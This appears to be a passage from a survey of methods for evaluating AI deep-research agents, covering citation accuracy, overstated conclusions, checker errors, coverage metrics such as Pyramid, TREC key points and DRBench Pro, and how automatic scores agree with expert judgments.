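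*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem in biomedical research. Of 4,863 citations, only about 35 had an invented identifier. But 15.9% of the real ones pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, so checking only that the papers exist would have missed nearly all the bad citations. Fabrication was concentrated in one model, GLM-5.1, which made up clinical trial registration numbers. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, depending on the system. These audits used different models, questions and standards of support, so they don't show that biomedical agents cite more accurately than others.

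Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the origin of such errors in open-source systems, where several agents pass material along a chain. They compare each agent's sentences only with what that agent received, and sort the errors into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the agent's input doesn't support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the input supports it, but that part of the input had no citation.
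- **Uncited output:** the agent dropped the citations.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept only some of the citations that the sentence needs.

The table shows the share of sampled sentences with any such error in AI-Q, a system from Nvidia.

| Agent's task | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|
| Copying snippets from one page | 4% |
| Summarising all the pages from a search | 62% |
| Writing research notes | 71% |
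| Assembling the final report (the orchestrator) | 31% |

In another system, MS-Agent, the agent that summarised one page at a time made errors in only 1% of sentences. Combining several pages seems to be harder than summarising one, although the systems also used different models, which may explain some of the difference.

In AI-Q, the note-writing agent made the most errors, but 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, partly because much of what the other agents write never reaches the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems. The researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original snippets instead of notes. Citation recall rose by about five percentage points, and the reports were no worse. A single score for the whole report would not have shown where to make these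 changes.

### Claims that go further than their sources

A yes-or-no check of whether each sentence has support can pass every sentence in a misleading report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. In one example, a report concluded that building images from tokens looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator. One of its sources showed a token-based model, Emu3, beating a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings, but a table in the same source showed Emu3 doing worse on an automatic test.

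To measure this "smoothing", a language model extracts a report's main conclusions. One agent searches all the report's cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches them for limits and counterevidence. A model groups the findings by topic so that related findings are compared with each other, and a judge scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading and 4 or more severe. These are the results for seven systems on one of four sets of questions.

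| System | Faithful | Materially misleading | Of which severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 18% | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14% | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 12% | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2% | 93% | 35% |

(Percentages are of all conclusions; the severe cases are included in the column before.)

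An agent assigned to find counterevidence will usually find some, and it has more to search when a report cites more documents. Gemini's agent cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT models, which could explain part of its poor result. However, among reports by the same system, Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the number of cited documents and smoothing. Longer reports did have slightly more smoothing.

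The researchers also suggest that agents smooth more when they don't read their sources. But reading less cannot be the main reason why systems differ, because Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and was still one of the two most faithful systems.

### When the checker is wrong

Checkers often flag correct claims. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 items that a checker had flagged as errors in answers based on European heart guidelines. Only 284 (47%) were real hallucinations, and 235 (39%) were the checker's own mistakes. The other 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a document. Repeated flags were more reliable. Of the items flagged in all four experimental setups, 56% were real hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

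Even a fairly accurate checker can produce such figures. Suppose a checker gives the right verdict on 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones. If Report A has 38 supported claims and two unsupported ones, the checker will on average wrongly flag 3.8 claims and rightly flag 1.8, so only about a third of its flags are real errors. If Report B has 35 supported claims and 15 unsupported ones, it will wrongly flag 3.5 and rightly flag 13.5, so about four-fifths are real errors. With the same checker, a flag is less likely to be a real error in a report where a smaller share of the claims are unsupported.

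The same checker also makes reports look more alike. It scores A at 86% instead of 95% and B at 66% instead of 70%, which shrinks the gap from 25 points to 20. A still ranks above B, but two checkers with different error rates can give the same report quite different scores.

Hirsch and colleagues compared their method's labels with human labels on 50 sentences from AI-Q. The two agreed 76% of the time (kappa 0.62), with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 86% on this sample. Two people labeling separately had a kappa of 0.71. The method has to distinguish hallucinations from three kinds of citation error, so some of its mistakes would not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a sentence has a problem.

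In *DeepFact*, PhD-level specialists working without help correctly judged only 60.8% of research claims with known answers, so a single expert's labels are a poor standard for testing a checker.

### Missing, changed and repeated sources

A link can fail because the page is gone, is behind a paywall, or is on a website that blocks programs. A page that blocks programs may still open in a reader's ordinary browser. Suppose 40 claims have links. The linked pages support 30 claims and fail to support four, and the other six pages don't open. Cheng and colleagues would count those six as failures, which gives 30 of 40, or 75%. *Thomson* leaves them out, which gives 30 of 34, or 88%. Counting them as failures penalises an agent that relies on subscription journals, while leaving them out rewards one that attaches broken links to weak claims. It is better to report the number of unopened pages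 alongside both percentages.

Pages also change after an agent reads them. In the audit of heart guidelines, 37 of the 606 flags were version mismatches. An agent might correctly report that 9% of rides replaced a car trip, but the operator might update the page to 11% before anyone checks. To check whether the agent read its source correctly, an evaluator needs a copy saved when the agent opened it. A later copy is also useful because readers who follow the link will see the newer page.

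An error is harder to detect when several sources repeat it. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes how a miscited claim spreads when later authors copy it without returning to the original. Suppose a bike-share operator wrongly announces that 30% of rides replace a car trip, and four news sites repeat it. A report that cites all four has a citation precision of 100% for that claim, and FACT counts four supported citations. Checking the claim on the open web may not help, because every model that votes could rely on the same four articles. The evaluator would have to trace each article to the announcement, count all four as one source, and then ask how the operator arrived at 30%.

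## Measuring coverage by what a report contains and omits

Omissions are harder to spot than false claims because nothing in the report points to them. A report on bike-share schemes could leave out the vans that move bikes between stations and still be accurate and well cited, and a reader who has never heard of the vans wouldn't notice. To measure coverage, an evaluator therefore needs a list, drawn from outside the report, of what it should contain. Most disputes about coverage scores are about where that list comes from and how much each point on it should count.

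### Weighting points by how many writers include them

In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau published the Pyramid method for evaluating summaries. Several people summarise the same material independently, and annotators divide the summaries into small units of content, which they match by meaning. *RubricAtlas* notes that Pyramid weights each unit by how many of the human summaries contain it. Nobody has to decide directly what is important. The name comes from the usual shape of the result, in which the top holds the few units that every writer includes and the bottom holds the many that only one writer includes.

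Suppose four transport researchers each write a short answer to the question about bike-share schemes and car trips. All four give the share of rides that replaced a car trip, three explain how researchers estimate it, two mention the vans, two mention people who used to take the bus, and one mentions parking. The weights are 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. A new report that covers only car trips and parking earns 4 + 1 = 5. The original formula compares this with the best possible total for a text with the same number of units, which is 4 + 3 = 7:

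$$\text{Pyramid score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the units in the text}}{\text{highest possible total for that many units}} = \frac{5}{7} = 0.71$$

This rewards a good choice of content more than coverage, because a text containing only the share of car trips would score 4/4. A later version bases the denominator on the number of units in an average human text. In this example, that number is three, and the units are worth 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the report with two units scores 0.56 and the text with one scores 0.44.

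The weights rest on the assumption that a point matters more if more writers mention it. This seems reasonable for short summaries, where writers have to drop most of the material, but it is riskier for research. If only one of the four researchers had noticed that the vans drive more miles than the bikes save, that point would get the lowest weight even though it could reverse the conclusion.

### Key points in the TREC competitions

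The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which many teams answer the same questions from the same documents. Since 2003, NIST assessors have graded some of the answers on key points. An assessor lists the points in the relevant documents and labels each one "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is useful but optional. The assessor then reads each answer and records which points it contains.

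In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated this process with a program called AutoNuggetizer and compared it with NIST's assessors at the 2024 competition. Teams had to use a collection of 113 million passages to write answers of up to 400 words to questions from Bing's search logs, such as how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade.

Nobody can read all 113 million passages, so the organisers pool the ones that the competing systems found, and a person or a language model judges only those for relevance. GPT-4o then reads the relevant passages and keeps updating a list of up to 30 points of at most 12 words each. It labels each point vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important. On the triangular trade, one vital point was that African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms, and one okay point was that the trade increased slavery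 within Africa.

For each answer, GPT-4o finally labels every point as supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score ignores optional points and gives no credit for partial support:

$$\text{Vital score} = \frac{\text{vital points that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital points}}$$

Across all questions, the automatic score ranked 45 sets of answers much as the assessors did. The Kendall correlation was 0.89 when assessors had edited the program's draft lists and matched the points by hand, so the two methods ranked about 94% of pairs in the same order. Within single questions, the average correlation was only 0.49, or about 75% of pairs. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic version is inadequate for diagnosing what is wrong with an individual answer.

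Much of the disagreement came from the lists. When the program used the assessors' edited lists and automated only the matching, the correlation within questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. This is encouraging because people need to write or edit each list only once, and software can then match it to any number of answers. Editing a list took an assessor about an hour per question, and writing one from scratch took about two and a half.

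The system-level figure is somewhat too high, though. On another 20 questions, for which the assessors wrote their own lists, the correlation was 0.73. Some of the drop comes from using fewer questions, since the correlation was 0.83 on 20 of the questions with edited lists. The rest could be because people who start from a program's draft keep many of its choices.

GPT-4o also graded more strictly than the assessors. Using the same edited lists, it rated 27% of the points as fully supported, while the assessors rated 36% that way, mostly because GPT-4o used "partly supported" nearly three times as often. Vital scores from software are therefore not comparable with those from people, even if both used the same list.

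The 2025 competition moved closer to deep research, although answers were still limited to 400 words. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes questions several sentences long that ask about many aspects of a subject. Four models now propose key points, and GPT-4.1 merges their lists. The organisers also group the points by sub-topic and count a sub-topic as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its points. Here are five points for a question about sport and society, with the labels for one answer.

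| Key point | Sub-topic | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial (vital) | Pay | Full |
| The Olympics and World Cup foster national pride (vital) | Culture | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management (vital) | Business | Partial |
| Sport fosters community identity | Society | Full |
| Leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Business | None |

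The vital score on these five points is 1/3, while sub-topic coverage is 2/4. Sub-topic coverage is a good way to check whether an answer ignored part of the question, but a single sentence can be enough to cover a sub-topic.

### Where the list comes from

A list made by pooling can include only points that at least one of the competing systems retrieved. Lists made in other ways have different gaps.

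Ning and colleagues took their key points from pages that people had clicked after typing the question into Bing. This brings the list closer to what readers were looking for, although a click shows only that a page seemed worth opening. Using these pages may also favour agents that search the same collection. When GPT Researcher switched from a commercial search engine to an archive of the web that matched the clicked pages, its coverage of the key points rose from 61% to 65%. The coverage of another agent, OpenDeepSearch, rose from 33% to 43%. Generally better search is a less likely explanation, because both agents' citation precision fell.

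Key point recall also matched people's overall preferences less closely than the study's other metrics did, with a kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.84 to 0.89. This may be because people comparing two reports can easily tell which is clearer but have trouble noticing what is missing.

ICAT, which Samarinas and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines coverage with a check of the claims. It splits a text into claims, looks for evidence for each one, and then works out which expected aspects of the topic the supported claims cover. If *F* is the share of claims that have support and *C* the share of aspects that those claims cover, the balanced version of the score is

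$$\text{ICAT} = \frac{2FC}{F + C}$$

With the ten key points as the aspects, and assuming that every key point in a report rests on a supported claim, the three invented bike-share reports get ICAT scores of 0.56 (A), 0.79 (B) and 0.85 (C). SAFE, which gives credit for any supported fact, ranked A above C. ICAT reverses that order because A's many accurate claims cover only four of the ten aspects.

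People can supply the aspects for ICAT, or a language model can generate them. Using a model takes little effort, but it may omit the same aspects as the agents being tested, especially if they run on similar models. Shared omissions will not affect the score.

Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR3-Eval*, choose the documents first and write the question afterwards. For each of 100 tasks, volunteers supplied their own files, such as PDFs, spreadsheets and videos. The researchers added web pages that contain necessary evidence, pages that are outdated or one-sided, and pages that are simply irrelevant. A model extracts the key points and people check them. Information recall is the share of these points that a report fully covers. Citation coverage concerns the documents instead:

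$$\text{Citation coverage} = \frac{\text{required documents that the report cites}}{\text{all required documents}}$$

As the amount of web text increased from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's recall of points from the web pages fell from 55% to 42%, and its citation coverage fell from 65% to 49%. Its recall of points from the user's own files stayed at about 60%. With a fixed collection, an evaluator knows that the missing information was there to find, but can ask only a narrower kind of question. The researchers dropped 105 of their 280 candidate tasks, some because they had several plausible interpretations, which is normal for real research questions.

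| Source of the list | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' own lists | Cheng and colleagues | Slow, and limited to what the experts think of |
| Published expert reports | *RubricAtlas* | Few fields have enough similar reports |
| Documents that competing systems found | Pradeep and colleagues | Misses what no system found |
| Pages that searchers clicked | Ning and colleagues | A click does not show that the page was useful |
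| Documents chosen in advance | Xie and colleagues | Suits narrower questions |
| Wikipedia links | Huang and colleagues | A link may not matter to the reader |
| A language model's knowledge | ICAT's automatic version | May share the agents' blind spots |

### Analyses that recur in expert reports

If the checklist comes from one published report, every other report is held to that author's choices. *RubricAtlas* divides 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and uses language models to identify the questions that reports of each type repeatedly address. For oil and gas producers, one question is which capabilities give a firm an advantage over its peers and whether that advantage can last. Of 21 reports, 14 addressed it, each for a different firm, so a checklist based on one of the other seven would omit it.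 The 8,160 checklist items specify what a report should analyze but not what it should conclude. For example, one item requires the report to name the firm's peers, and an industry average does not count.

A typical expert report covered only 54% of the questions for its type. Three reports together covered 79% on average, and ten covered 96%. Scoring agents only on the questions in each task's source report raised their scores by an average of 10.5 points. It also changed their ranking, which had a Kendall correlation of only 0.60 with the ranking based on all the questions.

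The best of ten agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59.5 out of 100 with one judge and 50.6 with another. A score this far below 100 does not mean that an expert would have done better, because a typical expert report leaves out nearly half the questions. The comparison is inexact, since the agents' scores also depend on how fully they answer each question.

The weights are the reverse of Pyramid's. A question that fewer than half of the expert reports address counts twice as much as a more common one, on the grounds that rarer questions call for deeper analysis. Claude also ranked first under five other sets of weights, but GLM-5.3 ranked first when only the common questions counted.

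*RubricAtlas* also tests whether the scores fall when content is removed. In each of 30 reports, the researchers deleted every passage that answered one chosen question, and two judges marked the report again. For the 27 chosen questions in the final list, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions that shared none of the deleted text changed by about 0.03, close to the change when a judge marked an unchanged report twice. The test is convincing, and other developers of coverage scores could easily copy it. Seven of the 27 scores did not fall with the first judge, and five did not fall with the second. Some may have been zero already, or the judge may have accepted a weaker passage from elsewhere in the report.

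### Breadth and depth in DRBench Pro

A count of covered points doesn't show whether a report has a little about everything or a lot about one thing. DRBench Pro, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, arranges the points in a tree to tell these apart.

The researchers began with 48 Wikipedia articles, two from each of 24 fields, on subjects such as the Taiping Rebellion, Apache Hadoop and the dungeon-exploration games called roguelikes. For each article, Claude Opus 4.8 chose 50 linked articles, then up to five links from each of those 50, and up to five more from each article added in that second step. Each link became an item about how the two subjects are related. In one chain, the items are that the 1980 game Rogue gave roguelikes their name, that a character who dies in Rogue stays dead, and that players got around this by copying their saved games.

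From each tree, Claude selected three sets of ten main branches and wrote one research question for each set, producing 144 questions with 44,102 items. Agents receive only the question, which is supposed to avoid naming the linked subjects. A check of 24 questions found eight of 7,385 possible names. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks each item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and only satisfied items count.

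The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. For an item *v*, let *x*(*v*) be 1 if the report covers it and 0 if not. At the end of a branch, breadth and depth both equal *x*(*v*). Higher up,

$$B(v) = 0.6\,x(v) + 0.4\,m(v)$$

$$D(v) = 0.25\,x(v) + 0.75\,d(v)\,\big[0.75 + 0.25\,x(v)\big]$$

Here *m*(*v*) is the plain average of the breadth scores directly below *v*. For depth, *d*(*v*) is a weighted average that puts the scores below *v* in order from highest to lowest and gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The part in square brackets reduces the credit for deeper items by a quarter if the report skips the item that connects them to the rest. For the whole report, breadth is the plain average over the main branches, and depth is the weighted average with the same halving weights. Overall coverage is the geometric mean:

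$$\text{Overall} = \sqrt{\text{Breadth} \times \text{Depth}}$$

Here is a small invented tree with three branches and nine items.

| Branch | Top item | Items below it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Effect on car trips | Survey methods; mileage of the vans |
| Money | Public subsidy | Sponsorship; fares |
| Safety | Injury rates | Helmets; cycle lanes |

Report E covers only the three top items. Each of its branches has a breadth of 0.6 and a depth of 0.25, so the whole tree has the same scores. Report F covers everything about traffic and nothing about money or safety. Its traffic branch scores 1 on both measures, so the report's overall breadth is 1/3 and its overall depth is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 0.57.

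| | Items covered | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report E | 3 of 9 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Report F | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

If F had discussed the survey methods and the vans but not the effect on car trips, the depth of its traffic branch would have been 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.56 instead of 1.

Real reports can differ just as much. On a question about the British entertainment executive Lew Grade, Perplexity's agent scored 27 for breadth and 55 for depth, while Grok 4.5 scored 54 and 30. Their overall scores were 39 and 40.

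The researchers tested 16 agents on reports from July and August 2026. These are the results for six of them.

| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Words per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 | 5,298 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 | 8,987 |
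| Gemma 4 31B | 32.00 | 30.43 | 34.82 | 630 |

All 16 agents scored higher for depth than for breadth, but this may be because the two scores are weighted differently. When there are ten branches, the best one gets half the weight in the depth score, whereas all ten count equally towards breadth.

The test also measures breadth less finely than one might expect from the number of items. In a full tree, the ten items nearest the root determine 60% of the breadth score, while the 250 items furthest from it, about 80% of the total, determine 16%. A few wrong verdicts near the root could therefore change a report's score noticeably. Gemini's verdicts are fairly accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.893 against human labels on 3,695 items from 12 reports.

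To test whether the tree is worth the extra effort, three experts rated each of 72 reports from 1 to 10. Six agents wrote the reports in answer to 12 questions. The table compares three ways of combining the same verdicts, with correlations calculated within each question and then averaged.

| Score compared with experts' ratings of overall quality | Kendall (tau-b) | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of breadth and depth | 0.751 | 0.833 |
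| Average of the coverage at each of the three levels | 0.615 | 0.718 |
| Flat count of covered items | 0.508 | 0.597 |

Most items are minor details at the third level, so a flat count largely measures those. Giving the three levels equal weight produces nearly half of the improvement in the Kendall correlation, and the more elaborate formulas produce the rest. The breadth and depth scores also correlated with the experts' separate ratings of each (Kendall correlations of 0.696 and 0.727). Twelve questions is a small sample, but the difference between 0.751 and 0.508 is large.

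Claude Opus 5 led in 23 of the 24 fields, but another Claude model had chosen the links and written the items. To check whether this favored Opus 5, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten of the cases. Opus 5 still had the highest average of four models, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, and their average ranks were almost equal (1.8 and 1.9). Some of Opus 5's advantage may come from the two Claude models making similar choices about what belongs in a report.

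### Objections to coverage scores

A report gets no credit for valuable content that isn't on the list, and including it leaves less room for the points that do count. A report can also lose credit for omitting something inessential. For example, a report on roguelikes by o3 Deep Research lost credit for leaving out the seed numbers that games use to generate large worlds, though Huang and colleagues themselves call this item an "optional technical extension".

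Such gaps in the list are less common when it draws on many expert reports or many competing systems. Evaluators could also ask people to look for useful content missing from the list, add it, and mark every report again. The effect of unexpected content may roughly even out when evaluators rank agents over 144 questions, unless one agent is consistently more original than the others, but it can't even out when they judge a single report.

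Wikipedia links reflect how an encyclopedia connects subjects, which may differ from what a particular reader needs. One question in DRBench Pro asks for a history of the temperance movement "without simply listing every organization or figure involved", but the marking gives credit for about 300 specific relations between subjects. A report that covered them all would be close to the list that the question asked the agent to avoid.

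Huang and colleagues' scores agree well with expert ratings, and a manual review found all 144 questions worth researching. These are good reasons to trust the ranking of reports, but they don't show that the individual items belong in a good answer. With 306 items per question, many probably don't. Experts could test this by labelling a sample of items as vital, optional or irrelevant, much as NIST's assessors do.

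Coverage scores also tend to rise with report length. In *RubricAtlas*, a report twice as long as another scored about 6 points more with one judge and 4 with the other. This is not necessarily a bias, because more content takes more words. Making a report 40% longer with irrelevant or repeated text had no detectable effect, although the test could not rule out gains of less than about three points. The test also did not include padding that is on topic but empty, which is the more likely kind.

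DRBench Pro reports similar results. When the researchers asked seven models to aim for 1,200 words on 24 of the questions, Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by almost half and its score fell from 49 to 43. Gemma 4 31B wrote more than before, and its score rose from 32 to 34. But length alone does not produce coverage. Grok 4.5 came second of the 16 agents with about 1,700 words per report, while Perplexity's agent wrote five times as much and scored five points lower.

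Shorter reports often leave out things the agent found. Across the seven models, reports failed to fully cover 47% of the items that the retrieved pages fully covered. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the items nearest the root but only 46% of those furthest away. A good editor might make similar cuts, but each one lowers the score. Setting a word limit, as TREC does, makes the comparison fairer because every agent has to choose what to include. Without a limit, evaluators should at least publish report lengths alongside coverage.

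A report can use many sources and still cover little of the important content. QRC-Eval's coverage score rewards a variety of websites, but 20 websites can all repeat the same press release, while one thorough city evaluation might contain eight of the ten key points about bike-share schemes. When Xie and colleagues let Qwen3-235B search the live web instead of the fixed collection, it covered more of the key points from the original web pages (39% instead of 33%) but cited fewer of the required documents (28% instead of 36%), probably because it found the same information on other pages. Citation coverage therefore works best with a fixed collection in which only the required documents contain the evidence. On the open web, it can penalise an agent for choosing an equally good alternative source.

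## How far the scores agree with human experts

Developers usually defend an automatic score by showing that it agrees with experts. The agreement they report ranges from barely half of all pairs of reports to a correlation of 0.995. In March 2026, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI examined what such figures depend on by studying ScholarQA-CS2, a test the institute developed.

### The test and its four metrics

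ScholarQA-CS2 has 200 computer science questions from real users. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each report on four metrics, and the overall score is their unweighted average.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Answer recall | Share of the expected points that the report covers |
| Answer relevance | Share of paragraphs that directly address the question |
| Citation precision | Share of citations that fully or partly support their claims |
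| Citation recall | Share of claims that their citations fully support |

Answer recall measures coverage, and the two citation metrics measure reliability. Hwang and colleagues included the fourth metric, answer relevance, because they had noticed that agents stray off topic more often than they invent things. None of the four measures writing quality.

Claude Opus 4 extracts candidate points from a pool of reports, and a further step merges them into a list of expected points. The experts ranked these lists against two alternatives on 25 questions. The pooled lists won 70% of their comparisons, compared with 40% for lists that a language model wrote without the reports and 28% for lists written by people.

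For the citation metrics, the judge reads excerpts that the agent supplies from its sources. If the agent supplies only a source's title, the citation can earn at most half credit.

### What the experts preferred

The researchers hired five experts, four with a PhD and one with a master's degree. An expert read three reports on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes per question. In two smaller settings, the experts also rated each report on the properties that the four metrics measure, which took about 90 minutes.

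| Setting | Questions | Pairs of reports | What the experts judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 200, assigned at random | 600 | Which report is better |
| Near-experts | 20, chosen by the experts as in or near their field | 60 | The four properties, then which report is better |
| Deep experts | 25, written by the experts on subjects they know intimately | 75 | The same |

In the first setting, the overall score agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, and two experts agreed with each other on 55.0%. There are three possible verdicts: the first report is better, the second is better, or they tie. If between a fifth and a third of verdicts are ties, random verdicts would agree only 33% to 36% of the time. The score therefore agrees with experts well above chance, and nearly as often as they agree with each other. It is still a poor guide to which of two reports a particular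 expert will prefer.

Kendall's correlation (tau-b) was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for systems. These are the final rankings of the six systems.

| System | Experts' rank | Score's rank |
|---|---|---|
| The Allen Institute's own agent | 1 | 1 |
| A small model trained on the institute's data | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

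The rankings differ on four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those four involve Elicit. These ranks give a tau of 0.47, so the reported 0.40 may be an average over the two halves of the question set. Without Elicit, tau rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where both experts agreed. On pairs of reports, removing Elicit raises the score's agreement with the experts from 51.6% to 58.9%, while the experts' agreement with each other rises only from 55% to 57%.

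Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting every report to the same format harmed Elicit's reports. That is plausible, but the higher figures still exclude Elicit, the system on which the score and the experts disagreed most. This disagreement matters to anyone who uses the leaderboard to choose an agent, because Elicit is ranked second.

### Ties and the choice of systems

A strict count treats two experts as disagreeing just as much when one prefers Report A and the other calls a tie as when they prefer opposite reports. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement between experts rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if cases where only one expert calls a tie earn half credit. Half credit can't produce that rise, because applying it to all of the remaining 45% of pairs would add only 22.5 points. Full credit would fit the figure if exactly one expert called a tie on about 28% of pairs and the experts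 chose opposite reports on about 17%. Half credit would then give 69%.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether two reports differ enough to mention, rather than which one is better. Ning and colleagues did not allow ties in DeepResearchGym, which removes the mild disagreements but also forces people to choose when they see no difference.

The choice of systems matters even more. The researchers recalculated both kinds of agreement for different subsets of the six.

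| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Score and experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| One good, one middling and one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| One good and one poor | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The scoring method is the same in every row, but its agreement with experts nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom. A developer who tested a score on one good agent and one poor one could truthfully report 84% agreement, but that figure would not show how well the score separates the leading agents. Each comparison between two systems probably rests on only about 40 pairs of reports, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 40-point gap is too large to be the result of sampling error.

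The choice of questions can have a similar effect. In the validation study for *ResearchQA* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), annotators with PhD-level expertise in eight fields compared answers from two retrieval systems and agreed with each other 84% of the time. But before the study, a language model had removed questions to which experts might give very different answers. Removing them makes scoring easier and probably raises agreement, but people often give deep research agents questions of this kind.

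A GPT judge that directly chose the better answer agreed with those annotators 71% of the time. Combining its preference with a score for the rubric items each answer covered raised agreement to 74%. The rubrics came from published survey articles, so they may have supplied some specialist knowledge the judge lacked.

### Asking about the property that the metric measures

Most validation studies compare every metric with the same overall preference, which can make a good metric look useless. In the main setting, answer recall matched the experts' preferences on 47.3% of pairs, citation precision on 42.3%, citation recall on 41.9% and answer relevance on 34.5%, about what chance would give.

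In the two smaller settings, the researchers could also compare each metric with the experts' ratings of the same property. For coverage, the experts said whether the report had covered everything they expected. For relevance, they marked irrelevant passages. For citations, they chose five to eight central claims from each report and checked them.

| Metric | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: same property | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: same property |
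|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Answer recall, which measures coverage, improves the most when compared with the near-experts' ratings of coverage instead of their overall preferences. Its correlation rises from zero to 0.49. The near-experts could recognize what the metric measures, but other qualities decided which report they preferred. Citation precision is the exception, because it matched their ratings of citations no better than it matched their overall preferences.

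It makes sense to validate quality, reliability and coverage separately, as Cheng and colleagues did for QRC-Eval. A coverage score should predict how experts judge a report's coverage. It need not predict whether they prefer the more complete report, since that depends on how much they value completeness.

In all three settings, the average of the four metrics matched overall preferences better than any single metric. The metrics evidently capture different parts of what people value, and one metric can offset another's errors.

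In the citation results, the experts and the judge had often checked different claims, so Hwang and colleagues ran another test in which 15 researchers in AI and language processing checked the same claims as the judge, 80 in all. The judge and the researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support (citation recall) and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim (citation precision). Agreement rose to 75% and 81% when Elicit, whose claims the researchers often found confusing, was excluded. These percentages are for yes-or-no verdicts on single claims, so they are not comparable with the percentages for pairs of reports.

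The judge was more lenient than the researcher in 85% of their disagreements. If that share applies to the 31% of claims on which they disagreed about full support, the judge's citation recall would be about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. A reader who takes such a score literally would think a report's claims are much better supported than they are. The ranking of agents could still be right if the judge is equally lenient with all of them.

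Du and colleagues had much better results with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the citation check for DeepResearch Bench. On 100 statements paired with links, the model agreed with people in 96% of the cases where they found support and 92% of those where they did not. One possible reason for the gap is that researchers in the ScholarQA-CS2 test had to reject a claim unless its sources supported every part of it, and judges may be more likely to overlook one unsupported detail than a citation that has nothing to do with the claim.

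### Near-experts and deep experts

The automatic score matched near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs, but matched those of deep experts, who know the most about the question, on 57.3%. The correlation was also lower with deep experts, at 0.25 compared with 0.50. For ratings of single properties, all four correlations were lower with deep experts, although three of the four agreement percentages were higher.

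Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. A specialist may, for instance, know which papers a claim should cite and not be satisfied with a source that merely supports it. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, however. The two percentages are 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +24 points. The two settings also used different questions, and the deep setting added a fifth expert and replaced Elicit with the agent Falcon. If anything, the absence of Elicit makes the result more striking, because leaving it out raised agreement in the main setting.

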